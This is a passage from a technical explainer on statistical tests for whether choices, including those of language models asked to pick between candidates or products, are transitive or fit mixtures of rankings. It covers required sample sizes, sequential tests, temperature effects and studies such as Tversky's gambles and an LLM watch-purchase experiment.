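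Two older models go further and give a formula for the frequencies, based on a score for each option. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the scores s are positive and P(x, y) = s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)). In Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, each option's appeal varies from moment to moment along a bell curve centred on its score, and the chooser takes whichever option appeals more at that moment. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, write both models as P(x, y) = F(w(x) − w(y)), where w is the score and F never falls as the gap between the scores grows. For Bradley-Terry, w is the logarithm of s. This form implies strong stochastic transitivity. If x scores at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps and so at least as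 large as either, which makes P(x, z) at least as large as both P(x, y) and P(y, z).

The Bradley-Terry model predicts the third frequency from the other two by multiplying their odds. Odds of 84 to 16 for KitKat over M&M's and 58 to 42 for M&M's over fruit snacks imply odds of about 7.25 to 1 for KitKat over fruit snacks, or 88%. The subjects chose KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time.

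A chooser can have a clear ranking and still fit neither formula. Shah and colleagues imagine someone who always takes the more economical of two cars if the difference in fuel economy is large, and otherwise leans towards the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 always beats car 4. Giving each car a single score cannot produce these probabilities. The first two require a larger gap in score between cars 1 and 2 than between cars 3 and 4, so the gap between cars 1 and 3 must also be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. But the last two probabilities require the opposite. The chooser still ranks the cars in order from 1 to 4, because each car beats every higher-numbered car more often than not.

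A failed fit is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency, even when statisticians describe it as cyclical. Singh and Davidov (2026) test graded comparisons, which record how much better one option did than the other, in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. They call three options a cyclical triad if the average margins around the triangle do not sum to zero. Suppose that, on average, Avery beats Blake by 2 points, Blake beats Casey by 2 and Avery beats Casey by only 1. The margins around the triangle are 2, 2 and −1, which sum to 3, so the triad is cyclical in their sense even though Avery clearly ranks first, Blake second and Casey third. They find persistent structure of this kind in American professional basketball results. This is evidence against giving each team a single strength score, but it doesn't by itself mean that three teams tend to beat one another in a circle.

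*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found plentiful evidence of people violating strong stochastic transitivity but little evidence of them violating the weak form. The citing paper's own model of noisy choice allows systematic violations of the strong form but not of the weak one. Showing that no ranking agrees with the system's majority choices requires a violation of weak stochastic transitivity, which is also the easier condition to test. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that for the strong form, and for the intermediate forms they examine, the expected number of answers a reliable test needs is infinite in the worst case, because the analyst may have to decide whether P(x, z) falls just short of P(x, y), and the two can be arbitrarily close.

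### The count for one triple

Suppose the analyst suspects, before collecting any data, that a model tends to pick Avery over Blake, Blake over Casey and Casey over Avery. If weak stochastic transitivity holds, the model must have a probability of one half or less of making at least one of these three choices. The analyst therefore tests each pair separately and declares a cycle only if the model makes all three choices significantly more than half the time.

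Running three tests does not require a stricter threshold for each, because a false alarm occurs only if all three succeed. One of them must then be the test for a pair whose true frequency is one half or less, and that test succeeds by luck at most 5% of the time. Requiring all three to succeed does reduce power. For a 95% chance that they all succeed, each must have a 98.3% chance (0.95^(1/3)).

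These two requirements determine the number of answers, n. If the true frequency is one half, the observed share of wins varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and it exceeds one half by more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time. That sets the threshold. If the true frequency is p, the share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p))/√n, and it stays above a point 2.121 standard deviations below p in 98.3% of cases. The threshold must be no higher than that point, which gives

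n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 2.121 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

For p = 0.6, the expression in square brackets is (0.822 + 1.039) / 0.1 = 18.6, and its square is about 347. An actual test needs slightly more answers because they come in whole numbers. With 352 answers per pair and a threshold of 192 wins, the false alarm rate is 4.9% and the power is 95%. The three pairs together take 1,056 answers, compared with three if a single contradiction is enough.

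The number of answers needed depends most on how strongly the system tends to favor one option in each pair. Halving the distance between that option's frequency and one half roughly quadruples the number. The table gives the number of answers needed per pair for a cycle in which all three frequencies are equal. The last two columns are for a search among 20 options, and each uses a different correction for the many tests involved.

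| True frequency on each pair | One triple chosen in advance | 20 options, correcting for pairs | 20 options, correcting for triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,410 | 3,320 | 3,840 |
| 0.6 | 347 | 820 | 950 |
| 0.7 | 81 | 196 | 227 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 79 | 93 |

### Searching among 20 options

Most analysts do not know in advance where a cycle will be. Twenty options form 1,140 triples, and a cycle can run in either direction around each, so there are 2,280 possible cycles. If the analyst tested every one with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm could be far higher than 5%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. The rate for each cycle is then 0.05/2,280, or about 0.00002, and the figure of 1.645 in the formula rises to 4.09. At true frequencies of 0.6, the test then requires about 950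 answers per pair, or about 180,000 answers across all 190 pairs.

The analyst can do better by correcting for the number of pairs. A false cycle of any length must include at least one pair for which the test wrongly put the frequency above one half, so this correction also covers cycles of four or more options. Testing 190 pairs in both directions takes 380 tests. Dividing 0.05 by 380 gives a threshold of 3.65 standard deviations and a count of about 820 answers per pair, or about 156,000 in all.

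Haddenhorst and colleagues also correct for the number of pairs, but they reach a much lower count by assuming that no pair's true choice frequency lies within some distance h of one half. The analyst can then accept the majority answer for each pair after ln(m(m − 1)/(2γ)) / (2h²) answers, rounded up, where m is the number of options and γ is the permitted error rate. For 20 options, h = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this gives 413 answers per pair, or 78,470 in all. The guarantee covers both false cycles and missed ones, so the analyst can also conclude with 95% confidence that there is no cycle.

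The saving depends on the claim that no pair of candidates has a true choice frequency of one half, which a log of forced choices seldom justifies. A model with no preference between two candidates has exactly that frequency. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, simulated a case with two such pairs. As the number of answers grew, a version of the procedure by Haddenhorst and colleagues wrongly declared the system transitive more often, at rates well above the intended 5%.

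Collecting the data in two stages also reduces the number of answers needed. The analyst first explores all 190 pairs with a modest number of repeats and picks the most suspicious cycle, then discards those answers and tests that cycle on fresh ones. The second stage needs only 1,056 answers, the same number as for a triple chosen in advance, however many triples the first stage searched. If the first stage picks the wrong cycle, the analyst may miss a real one, but the false alarm rate stays at 5%. That limit would not hold if the analyst used the same answers to find the cycle and to test it.

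The Bonferroni correction also wastes some power. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that power falls quickly as options are added, and recommend testing all the inequalities at once. Such a test can combine moderate evidence from several pairs, none of which would pass a strict threshold alone.

A test of how well Bradley-Terry fits can need fewer answers per pair when there are more options. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows that with n options and k answers for each pair, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Doubling the number of options therefore helps as much as doubling the repeats, because the paper's test pools small misfits across all pairs. With 20 options, a lone three-option cycle affects only three of the 190 pairs, and the other 187 add little except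 more chances of a false alarm. So an analyst with a handful of answers per pair may be able to reject Bradley-Terry convincingly but unable to confirm even one cycle.

### What counts as a repeat

All these counts assume that the answers are independent and that the frequencies do not change during the test. Independence is hard to achieve in experiments on people, because subjects remember what they chose. Tversky mixed irrelevant gambles in with the ones he was studying so that his subjects would forget their earlier answers. Regenwetter and colleagues set aside the results of many later studies partly because some used no such decoys and some let subjects change earlier choices.

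When each question is sent in a new call with no stored history, a language model has no access to its earlier answers. The answers are not independent if the analyst asks many questions in one conversation, because the earlier answers are part of the input for later ones. They are also not independent if the firm's software saves an answer and returns it whenever the same question comes up.

Even mild correlation between answers can greatly reduce the information they provide. Suppose the analyst collects 350 answers about a pair, ten from each of 35 conversations, and answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. The standard formula for grouped data divides the total by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 350 answers provide as much information as 125 independent ones.

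Temperature also affects the count. When a model answers with one of two tokens and does not reason first, setting the temperature to T raises the odds between the tokens to the power 1/T. If a model picks Avery 60% of the time at temperature 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.5 they rise to 2.25 to 1, and the model picks Avery 69% of the time. Changing the temperature never moves a frequency across 50% as long as the temperature stays above zero, so a system that violates weak stochastic transitivity at one such temperature violates it at every other. An analyst can therefore test at temperature 0.5, where the count for the single triple falls from about 350 answers per pair to about 88.

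At temperature zero, the model in principle always picks the likelier token, so 350 identical answers to the same question give no more information than one. But that one answer shows which option has the majority, so a cycle in three calls would prove that weak stochastic transitivity fails at higher temperatures too. Two things weaken this inference. Answers can vary between calls even at temperature zero, and when the model is nearly indifferent, a tiny difference in computation could change its pick. A model that reasons before answering also takes the likeliest token at every step of its reasoning, and the conclusion it reaches may not be the one it reaches most often at a higher temperature.

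### Reading the probability instead of estimating it

Wasson and colleagues avoided repeating each question by reading the probabilities of the two answer tokens from a single query. If the model gives the token "1" a probability of 0.57 and the token "2" 0.38, then P(x, y) = 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.38) = 0.6. The remaining 0.05 belongs to other tokens, and the analyst should check whether these are refusals, ties or different spellings of the same answers.

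A probability read directly from the model has no sampling error. If three queries show that the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 each, they establish a violation of weak stochastic transitivity that would take about 1,000 sampled answers to show. Checking every triple among 20 options takes 190 queries instead of 156,000 sampled answers, and it needs no correction for multiple tests because there is no sampling error. The result holds only for the exact prompt, including the order of the two options.

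The token probabilities from a single query do not give the choice probability of a model that reasons first, because that probability is an average over the lines of reasoning the model might follow, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose 60% of those lines favour Avery, after which the model gives Avery's token a probability of 0.99, and the other 40% favour Blake, after which Avery's token gets 0.01. The true choice probability is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, but a single query will return either 0.99 or 0.01, and neither is a good estimate. The analyst therefore has to sample the reasoning about as many times as when counting answers. With the reasoning turned off, one query would be enough, but the result would describe a configuration that the firm may not use.

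### Tversky's gamblers

Noise cannot explain every cycle. Tversky described an employer who cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer picks the one with more experience. Suppose Avery scores 120 and has six years' experience, Blake scores 123 and has four, and Casey scores 126 and has two. The employer picks Avery over Blake and Blake over Casey on experience, then Casey over Avery on the score. A hiring model that follows this rule will produce the same cycle no matter how many times the analyst repeats the questions.

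To test whether people behave this way, Tversky built five gambles, a to e, in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. He expected some people to pick the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing a with e. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, he invited back the eight whose choices suggested this pattern. Each student then chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions.

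One subject picked a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but picked a over e in only 15%. The majority choices of six of the eight subjects violated weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky tested each subject with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit with and without this condition, and rejected the condition at the 5% level for five of them.

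Tversky's test had an error that most readers missed. He compared his statistic with a chi-square distribution, the usual reference for such ratios, which doesn't apply when the hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best-fitting frequencies lie on its boundary, here at exactly one half. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, worked out the correct way to test such hypotheses. When they used the correct distribution, only one of Tversky's violations remained significant, according to Regenwetter and colleagues, who also found more than 600 citations of Tversky over the previous 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

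Tversky's calculation also overstated some of the misfit. For the subject just described, the order a, b, c, d, e conflicted with three frequencies. Tversky set those three to one half and obtained a statistic of 11.82. An order with a in last place also conflicts with three frequencies, but setting those to one half gives a statistic of only 9.33, which is a better fit.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, consider the 1985 analysis too conservative. Using more accurate methods, they find significant violations for three of the eight subjects. They also cite a Bayesian analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober that found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six. Different statistical analyses of the same 1,600 answers have therefore found five, one, three and six subjects to be inconsistent.

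The simple test for a cycle chosen in advance also flags three subjects. It needs no correction for searching, because Tversky predicted the cycle before the main experiment. With 20 answers per pair, the threshold is 15 wins, which a fair coin reaches 2.1% of the time. The three subjects reached it on all five links of the predicted cycle. Each had at least one link at exactly 15, so none would pass a threshold corrected for testing eight people. But if all eight satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, the chance of three or more false alarms would be less than one in 2,000. So at least some of these people very probably had cyclic majorities, although we can't tell from the data with much confidence which ones.

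Twenty answers were enough only because the majorities were large, often 80% or more. Tversky also chose both the gambles and the subjects to make cycles likely, so his results are weak evidence of how common cycles are. When Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with new subjects, weak stochastic transitivity fitted all of them. Even a clear rejection of weak stochastic transitivity shows only that no single ranking underlies the majorities, because a person who switches between several rankings can produce the same frequencies.

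### Logs that someone checks as they grow

The counts so far apply only if the analyst fixes the number of answers in advance and tests once. A firm that monitors a deployed model is more likely to check the log every week and raise an alarm the first time a result looks significant. Repeated checking increases the false alarm rate. Someone who tests a fair coin for bias in either direction at the 5% level after every 100 flips, up to 1,000, will declare it biased about 19% of the time. A false alarm is certain eventually if there is no limit on the number of checks.

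An anytime-valid test keeps its false alarm rate no matter when the analyst looks or stops. The analyst can build one by imagining a bet against the claim that the model picks Avery over Blake at most half the time. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 dollar and multiplies it by 1.2 each time the model picks Avery and by 0.8 each time it picks Blake. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1/20. The analyst can therefore check after every answer and declare a majority for Avery as soon as the stake reaches 20 dollars.

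If the true frequency is 0.6, this takes about 150 answers on average. To certify a cycle, the analyst runs one such bet for each of the three pairs and waits until all three have reached 20 dollars. For a search among 20 options, the target rises to 380 × 20 = 7,600 dollars, and a pair with a true frequency of 0.6 takes about 450 answers on average, compared with 820 in the fixed design. Betting takes fewer answers on average because the analyst can stop early when the evidence happens to be strong, but an unlucky run can take much longer.

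Haddenhorst and colleagues designed their tests for data that arrive one answer at a time. They assume that no frequency lies within h of one half, and the analyst asks about a pair until one option leads by a set number of wins. For 20 options, h = 0.1 and 5% error, that lead is about 21 wins, and reaching it takes at most about 105 answers per pair on average. The whole search takes about 20,000 answers, a quarter as many as their fixed design.

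Without the assumption, a test may never reach a decision on a pair whose true frequency is exactly one half, and Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that no reliable test can avoid this. A practical test therefore needs a limit on the number of answers and a third possible result, "undecided".

They also improved the search by letting the analyst stop as soon as the decided pairs form a cycle, because no later answer about the other pairs could remove it. In simulations with randomly generated frequencies, a basic version that waited until every pair was decided took an average of 5,273 answers to find that four options violated weak stochastic transitivity, and 55,727 for eight. The improved version needed far fewer, and its average mostly fell as options were added, because random frequencies among more options contain more cycles. The search would not get easier in this way for a real system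 with a single cycle among many options. Concluding that there is no cycle takes longer, because the analyst must decide almost every pair, at least 183 of the 190 for 20 options.

### Menus with more than two options

Many systems choose from longer lists, such as ten resumes or fifty products. Researchers usually extend the noise model to these lists with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on the list. If a model picks Avery twice as often as Blake when they are the only candidates, that ratio must stay the same after the firm adds Casey. The condition holds exactly when each option has a fixed positive score and the model picks it with probability equal to its score divided by the total score of the list. For lists of two, this is the Bradley-Terry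 formula.

Like Bradley-Terry, the condition requires more than a ranking. Suppose a model picks Avery and Blake equally often, and the firm then adds a candidate nearly identical to Blake. The model might still pick Avery half the time and split its other picks evenly between the two similar candidates. The odds of Avery against Blake would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the condition, but the choices would not be contradictory. A violation therefore rules out one model of noise but does not show whether the system has a stable ranking.

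The condition is also hard to test. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, report Luce's estimate that it would take thousands of answers to compare the odds in a menu of two with those in a menu of three. Economists have proposed formal tests since 1977, but in simulations by Cheng and Long, these often rejected data that satisfied the condition and accepted data that didn't, even in very large samples.

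Seshadri and Ugander proved that the number of answers any test needs to detect every violation of size δ grows at least in proportion to √d/δ², apart from a factor that depends on how the menus overlap. Here d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus under study, and δ is the largest difference between the probability the system gives to any event and the probability under the closest system that satisfies the condition.

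For all pairs of n options, d is n(n − 1), and the minimum grows in proportion to n/δ². If every possible menu counts, d is about n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the minimum grows exponentially. The table shows how fast the minimum rises in each case, but its figures are not numbers of answers, because the proof leaves constants open.

| Options | √d if only pairs count | √d if all menus count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 72 |
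| 20 | 19.5 | 3,238 |
| 30 | 29.5 | about 127,000 |

The exponential growth arises because a violation can occur on any menu. A model might satisfy the condition on every menu of up to 16 products and violate it on certain menus of 17, and a test guaranteed to catch every violation must allow for that. The theorem concerns this worst case, but a particular violation may be easy to find. Many published demonstrations needed only one pair and one menu of three.

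The theoretical minimum number of answers grows with the square root of d, which is slower than the growth classical chi-square tests require. Those tests estimate the frequency of every option on every menu, which takes a number of answers proportional to d itself. For pairs, Makur and Singh constructed a test whose requirements grow at the same rate as the minimum, so the slower growth is achievable. Seshadri and Ugander suggest testing only the menus that matter for the problem at hand. A firm that shows its model only pairs and triples of 20 candidates has a d of 3,800, and it can ignore violations on longer menus until it starts to use them.

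## The view that varying answers come from several rankings

A hiring model might use three rankings of the same candidates, each on a third of its calls: Avery, Blake, Casey; Blake, Casey, Avery; and Casey, Avery, Blake. Two of the three rankings put Avery above Blake, two put Blake above Casey, and two put Casey above Avery, so the model makes each of these choices two thirds of the time. With enough answers, a test of weak stochastic transitivity would detect a cycle, even though every answer follows one of the three rankings.

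Regenwetter and colleagues tell the same story about a dissertation adviser. Her student offers her two of three meeting places at a time, and she always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her choices have exactly these frequencies, and the student starts to doubt her rationality. He has rediscovered the voting paradox that Condorcet published in 1785, in which majority votes by people with consistent rankings form a cycle. In this case the adviser casts all the votes, using a different ranking each day.

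Researchers model this possibility with the random utility model. Each answer follows a strict ranking drawn from a fixed probability distribution over rankings, so P(x, y) is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. On a longer menu, the probability of picking x is the total probability of the rankings that put x above every other option. The model allows any rankings in any proportions, as long as the proportions are the same for every menu. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) contrast this model, in which preferences vary and responses are free of error, with the noise view, in which the preference is fixed and the responses contain errors.

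### The triangle condition

No ranking can put Avery above Blake, Blake above Casey and Casey above Avery. Any ranking satisfies at most two of the three, so the average over a mixture of rankings is also at most two:

P(Avery, Blake) + P(Blake, Casey) + P(Casey, Avery) ≤ 2.

The same limit applies to the cycle in the other direction. Most papers call this condition the triangle inequality and write it as P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1, which is equivalent because P(z, x) = 1 − P(x, z).

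If the three rankings are used equally often, each pick in the cycle occurs two thirds of the time and the sum is exactly 2. This is the strongest evenly balanced cycle that a mixture of rankings can produce. If a model makes each of the three picks 80% of the time, the sum is 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

Choice frequencies can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate this condition, or the other way round. In Si's example, a chooser picks a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% and a over c only 60%. All three majorities agree with the ranking a, b, c. But a mixture that fits the first two frequencies puts b above a 10% of the time and c above b 10%, so it must put a above c at least 80% of the time. One ranking with a lot of noise on the last pair can explain these frequencies, but a mixture of rankings cannot. The opposite is true of the two-thirds cycle. An analyst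 who wants to exclude both explanations has to reject both models, which a cycle with 80% on each pair would allow.

Mixtures also account for some of the odd frequencies in the previous section. Si shows that the snack choices that violated strong stochastic transitivity can arise without any noise if, from best to worst, 58% of people rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks; 23% rank them fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank them fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank them KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's.

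### How many answers the condition needs

Suppose the analyst names the cycle in advance and collects n independent answers for each of its three pairs. If the true sum is 2, the sum of the observed shares has a standard deviation of at most √(2/3)/√n. If all three true frequencies are p, the standard deviation is √(3p(1 − p))/√n. For a 5% false alarm rate and 95% power, the distance between 3p and 2 must cover 1.645 standard deviations of each kind, which gives

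n = [1.645 × (√(2/3) + √(3p(1 − p))) / (3p − 2)]².

For p = 0.8, this is about 39 answers per pair. An analyst can collect 40 answers for each of the three pairs and reject the random utility model if at least 89 of the 120 follow the cycle.

| True frequency on each leg | Answers per pair to reject weak stochastic transitivity | Answers per pair to reject every mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
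| 0.6 | 347 | No number is enough |
| 0.7 | 81 | About 700 |
| 0.75 | 49 | About 106 |
| 0.8 | 31 | About 39 |

For strong cycles, ruling out mixtures takes only slightly more answers than ruling out a single noisy ranking. The number needed rises steeply as the frequencies approach two thirds. Below two thirds, more data cannot help, because a mixture of rankings explains the answers. An analyst who searches 20 options for a cycle, with a Bonferroni correction for all 2,280 possible cycles, needs about 125 answers per pair at a frequency of 0.8.

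Lowering the temperature to reduce the number of answers needed can change the result of the triangle test. In a model that answers with a single token, a frequency of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Doubling the temperature lowers the odds to 2 to 1 and the frequency to two thirds, so a mixture of rankings can now explain a cycle of three such frequencies, which no mixture could explain before. Lowering the temperature can create a violation. Three frequencies of 0.6 sum to 1.8, which is within the limit of 2, but at half the temperature each rises to 0.69 and the sum rises to 2.08. The result for weak stochastic transitivity is the same at every temperature above zero, but the result for the triangle condition can change, so the analyst has to test at the setting the firm uses.

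Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, observed this effect in 20 open-weight models that chose between gambles like Tversky's. They read the choice probabilities directly from the answer tokens for 30 combinations of gambles and question format. On average, a model satisfied the random utility conditions in 25.2 of the 30 combinations at a temperature of 0.2 and in 28.1 at a temperature of 2. They don't attribute the increase to more coherent preferences, because raising the temperature pushes every probability towards one half. A model that answers every question at random has three frequencies of one half, which sum to 1.5 and satisfy the conditions.

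### Pooling answers from several sources

A log often combines answers from several prompts, presentation orders or copies of a system. If each source satisfies the random utility model and its share of the answers is the same on every menu, the pooled log satisfies the model too.

Suppose one source draws ranking r with probability μ₁(r), another draws it with probability μ₂(r), and a share w of the answers on every menu comes from the first. A pooled answer then follows r with probability wμ₁(r) + (1 − w)μ₂(r). These probabilities are never negative, add up to 1 over all rankings, and do not depend on the menu, so the pooled answers also come from a fixed distribution over rankings. The same argument covers more sources, added one at a time.

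Weak stochastic transitivity, by contrast, can fail in pooled data even when every source satisfies it. If three sources each follow a different one of the three rankings at the start of this section, none contradicts itself, but pooling them in equal shares produces a majority cycle. An analyst who finds only a majority cycle in pooled data therefore can't tell whether any one source is inconsistent. If the pooled data violate the triangle condition, either at least one source violates it or the shares differed between menus.

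A source's share of the answers can easily vary from question to question by accident. Suppose one source always ranks the candidates Avery, Blake, Casey and another always ranks them in reverse. If the firm's software happens to send the questions about Avery and Blake and about Blake and Casey to the first source, and those about Casey and Avery to the second, the pooled log shows a cycle in which Avery is chosen over Blake, Blake over Casey, and Casey over Avery, each 100% of the time. Updating the model halfway through a test can have the same effect. The analyst can prevent this by shuffling the menus so that each source answers the same share of every menu. For the same reason, asking every question equally often in both presentation orders cannot create a violation that neither order shows on its own.

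### Six or more options

With pairwise menus and up to five options, an analyst needs to check only the triangle conditions. Five options form ten triples, each with two possible cycles, which gives 20 conditions. If the choice frequencies satisfy all 20, some mixture of rankings explains them. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a technical companion to the paper by Regenwetter and colleagues, states this solution explicitly and extends the test to seven options without listing the conditions in full.

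Choices can meet every triangle condition even when no mix of rankings could produce them. For example, a firm uses a model to compare three managers and their three deputies, one for each manager. The model always picks a manager over another manager's deputy, and in every other pair it picks each person half the time. The frequencies around any triple sum to at most 2, so every triangle condition holds.

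But no mixture of rankings can produce these frequencies. The model always picks the first manager over the second deputy and the second manager over the first deputy, so every ranking in the mixture must have them in that order. If one of these rankings also put both deputies above their own managers, it would run from the first deputy to the first manager, the second deputy, the second manager and back to the first deputy, which is impossible. The same holds for any two deputies, so each ranking can put at most one deputy above their own manager. The frequencies with which the three deputies beat their own managers can therefore sum to at most 1, but here they sum to 1.5.

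As Regenwetter and colleagues warn, a rejection under forced choice need not mean that the chooser is intransitive. In this example, the model might hold a sensible view of the six people, in which managers rank above other managers' deputies and the remaining pairs are too different to compare. That view is transitive but incomplete, and it could still lead to a rejection if the model chose at random within those remaining pairs whenever the prompt forced a choice.

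### Longer menus

This view's simplest implication for menus of three or more options is regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu can never raise the probability of picking one that was already there. This holds because any ranking with Avery at the top of the longer menu also has Avery at the top of the shorter one. If an AI system picks Avery over Blake half the time, but picks Avery 60% of the time once Casey is added, no mixture of rankings can explain the increase. Detecting an increase of this size with 5% false alarms and 95% power takes about 530 answers on each of the two menus.

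Many patterns of choice that violate Luce's condition still satisfy regularity. In the previous section, for example, adding a near-copy of Blake to the menu doubled the odds of Avery against Blake. A mixture of rankings can produce this result if half of them put Avery first and the other half put Blake and the copy in the top two places, in either order.

Regularity on every menu guarantees that a mixture of rankings exists when there are three options, but not when there are four. Suppose a model picks Avery over Blake half the time, and still picks Avery half the time if Casey or Drew joins the menu alone, but only 30% of the time if both join. These choices satisfy regularity, because Avery's share never rises as the menu grows, but no mixture can produce them. Since adding Casey alone doesn't lower Avery's share, none of the rankings that put Avery above Blake can put Casey above Avery.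 The same is true of Drew. Adding both should therefore leave Avery's share at 50%, yet it falls to 30%.

The Block-Marschak inequalities cover all such cases. Let p(x, D) be the probability of picking x from menu D. There is one inequality for each menu D and each option x in it. It requires that the sum of p(x, E) over all menus E that contain D not be negative, where a term has a plus sign if E has an even number of options beyond those in D and a minus sign if it has an odd number. For the menu of Avery and Blake, with Casey and Drew as possible additions, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, which violates the inequality.

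The total can't be negative in a mixture because it is the probability that the options ranked below x are exactly the other members of D. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) reports that Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that the inequalities are necessary, and that Falmagne showed in 1978 that they are also sufficient if the log covers every possible menu. The number of inequalities for n options is n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 32 for four options and more than two million for 18.

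### Measuring the distance to the nearest mixture

Checking inequalities one at a time becomes impractical long before 18 options, so researchers use geometry to test them all together. With three options, the frequencies P(Avery, Blake), P(Blake, Casey) and P(Casey, Avery) are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Each of the six rankings is a corner of the cube, and the mixtures of rankings fill the solid spanned by those corners. Such a solid, in any number of dimensions, is called a polytope. Here it is the cube with two corners cut off, the ones where the model's three choices always form a cycle. If all three frequencies are 80%, the point lies outside the polytope, 0.23 away from the nearest mixture, where all three are two thirds.

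The test measures the distance from the observed frequencies to the polytope and checks whether chance could have produced it. The usual method is the bootstrap, which builds many artificial logs by drawing answers at random from the real one and measures how much the distance varies across them. An ordinary bootstrap can give the wrong error rate if the true frequencies lie on an edge or corner of the polytope. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, devised a version that controls the false alarm rate in those cases too.

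They developed it for spending, where the number of possible baskets is infinite. Only the revealed preferences matter, so they made the problem finite by counting all baskets on one stretch of a budget line as the same choice if they are affordable in exactly the same other weeks. In the coffee and tea example, coffee was more expensive in week 1 and tea in week 2. An agent whose ranking favours more over less can buy more of the more expensive product than of the cheaper one in at most one of those weeks, because doing so in both is the contradiction that violated GARP. If the firm can put the agent in each week many times, the frequencies of such purchases in the two weeks can sum to at most 1 under any mixture of these rankings. An agent that makes them 60% of the time in each week is therefore not following any such mixture.

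Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to British household spending on up to five groups of goods. The estimated frequencies lay outside the polytope, but not by a statistically significant amount. When one mixture of rankings fits, many others usually fit equally well, so the test cannot be used to identify which rankings people hold.

The main obstacle is computation. Eighteen options have about 6.4 quadrillion rankings, each a corner of the polytope. Smeulders and colleagues avoided listing them all by starting with a few rankings and repeatedly searching for another that brings the mixture closer to the data. But each search is a hard problem too. Finding the nearest mixture is NP-hard, so a method guaranteed to be fast in every case would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which none is known.

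Chang and colleagues made the search much faster by describing rankings as routes through a network. Each route starts from the empty set and adds all the options one at a time, from worst to best. Each step corresponds to one Block-Marschak inequality, whose total is the share of rankings that take that step. Eighteen options have about 2.4 million steps, which a graphics processor can handle together, and finding a useful new ranking becomes a search for the shortest route. If the log lacks some menus, the algorithm treats their frequencies as unknowns and chooses the values that fit best. On a data set with 25 options, the method cut the time for a full test from 57 hours to about 25 minutes. Memory is now the main limit. A processor with 32 gigabytes can handle up to 24 options if the log covers many menus and up to 35 if it covers few.

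### Seventeen million watch purchases

Chang and colleagues also tested two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They told each model that it was buying one Apple Watch for itself and had to reply with only the number of its choice. They used every menu of two or three watches from a set of 18, plus a 3% sample of the longer menus, for a total of 8,807 menus. They presented each menu to each model 2,000 times, shuffling the watches every time, for more than 17 million answers per model.

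| Model | Distance to the nearest mixture | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 | 0.000 |

Neither model's choices fit any mixture of rankings. The new algorithm took about two minutes per test, while older methods had not finished after 24 hours. The distances are hard to interpret because they are sums of discrepancies over thousands of menus. If spread evenly across the menus, GPT-6 Luna's distance would be equivalent to moving about 10 percentage points from one watch to another on each menu, and DeepSeek's about 5. The difference between the two models is significant at the 10% level.

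A habit of always picking the first watch listed cannot explain the result. Because the order was random, that habit would give every watch on a menu the same probability, as would an equal mixture of all the rankings. A subtler effect of order could explain it if a model has one fixed ranking but compares only the first three watches listed and picks the best of them. From a menu of the three best watches, the model never picks the second best. When a fourth watch is added, the best one is listed last a quarter of the time, and the model then picks the second best. The second-best watch's share rises from zero to 25%, which violates regularity.

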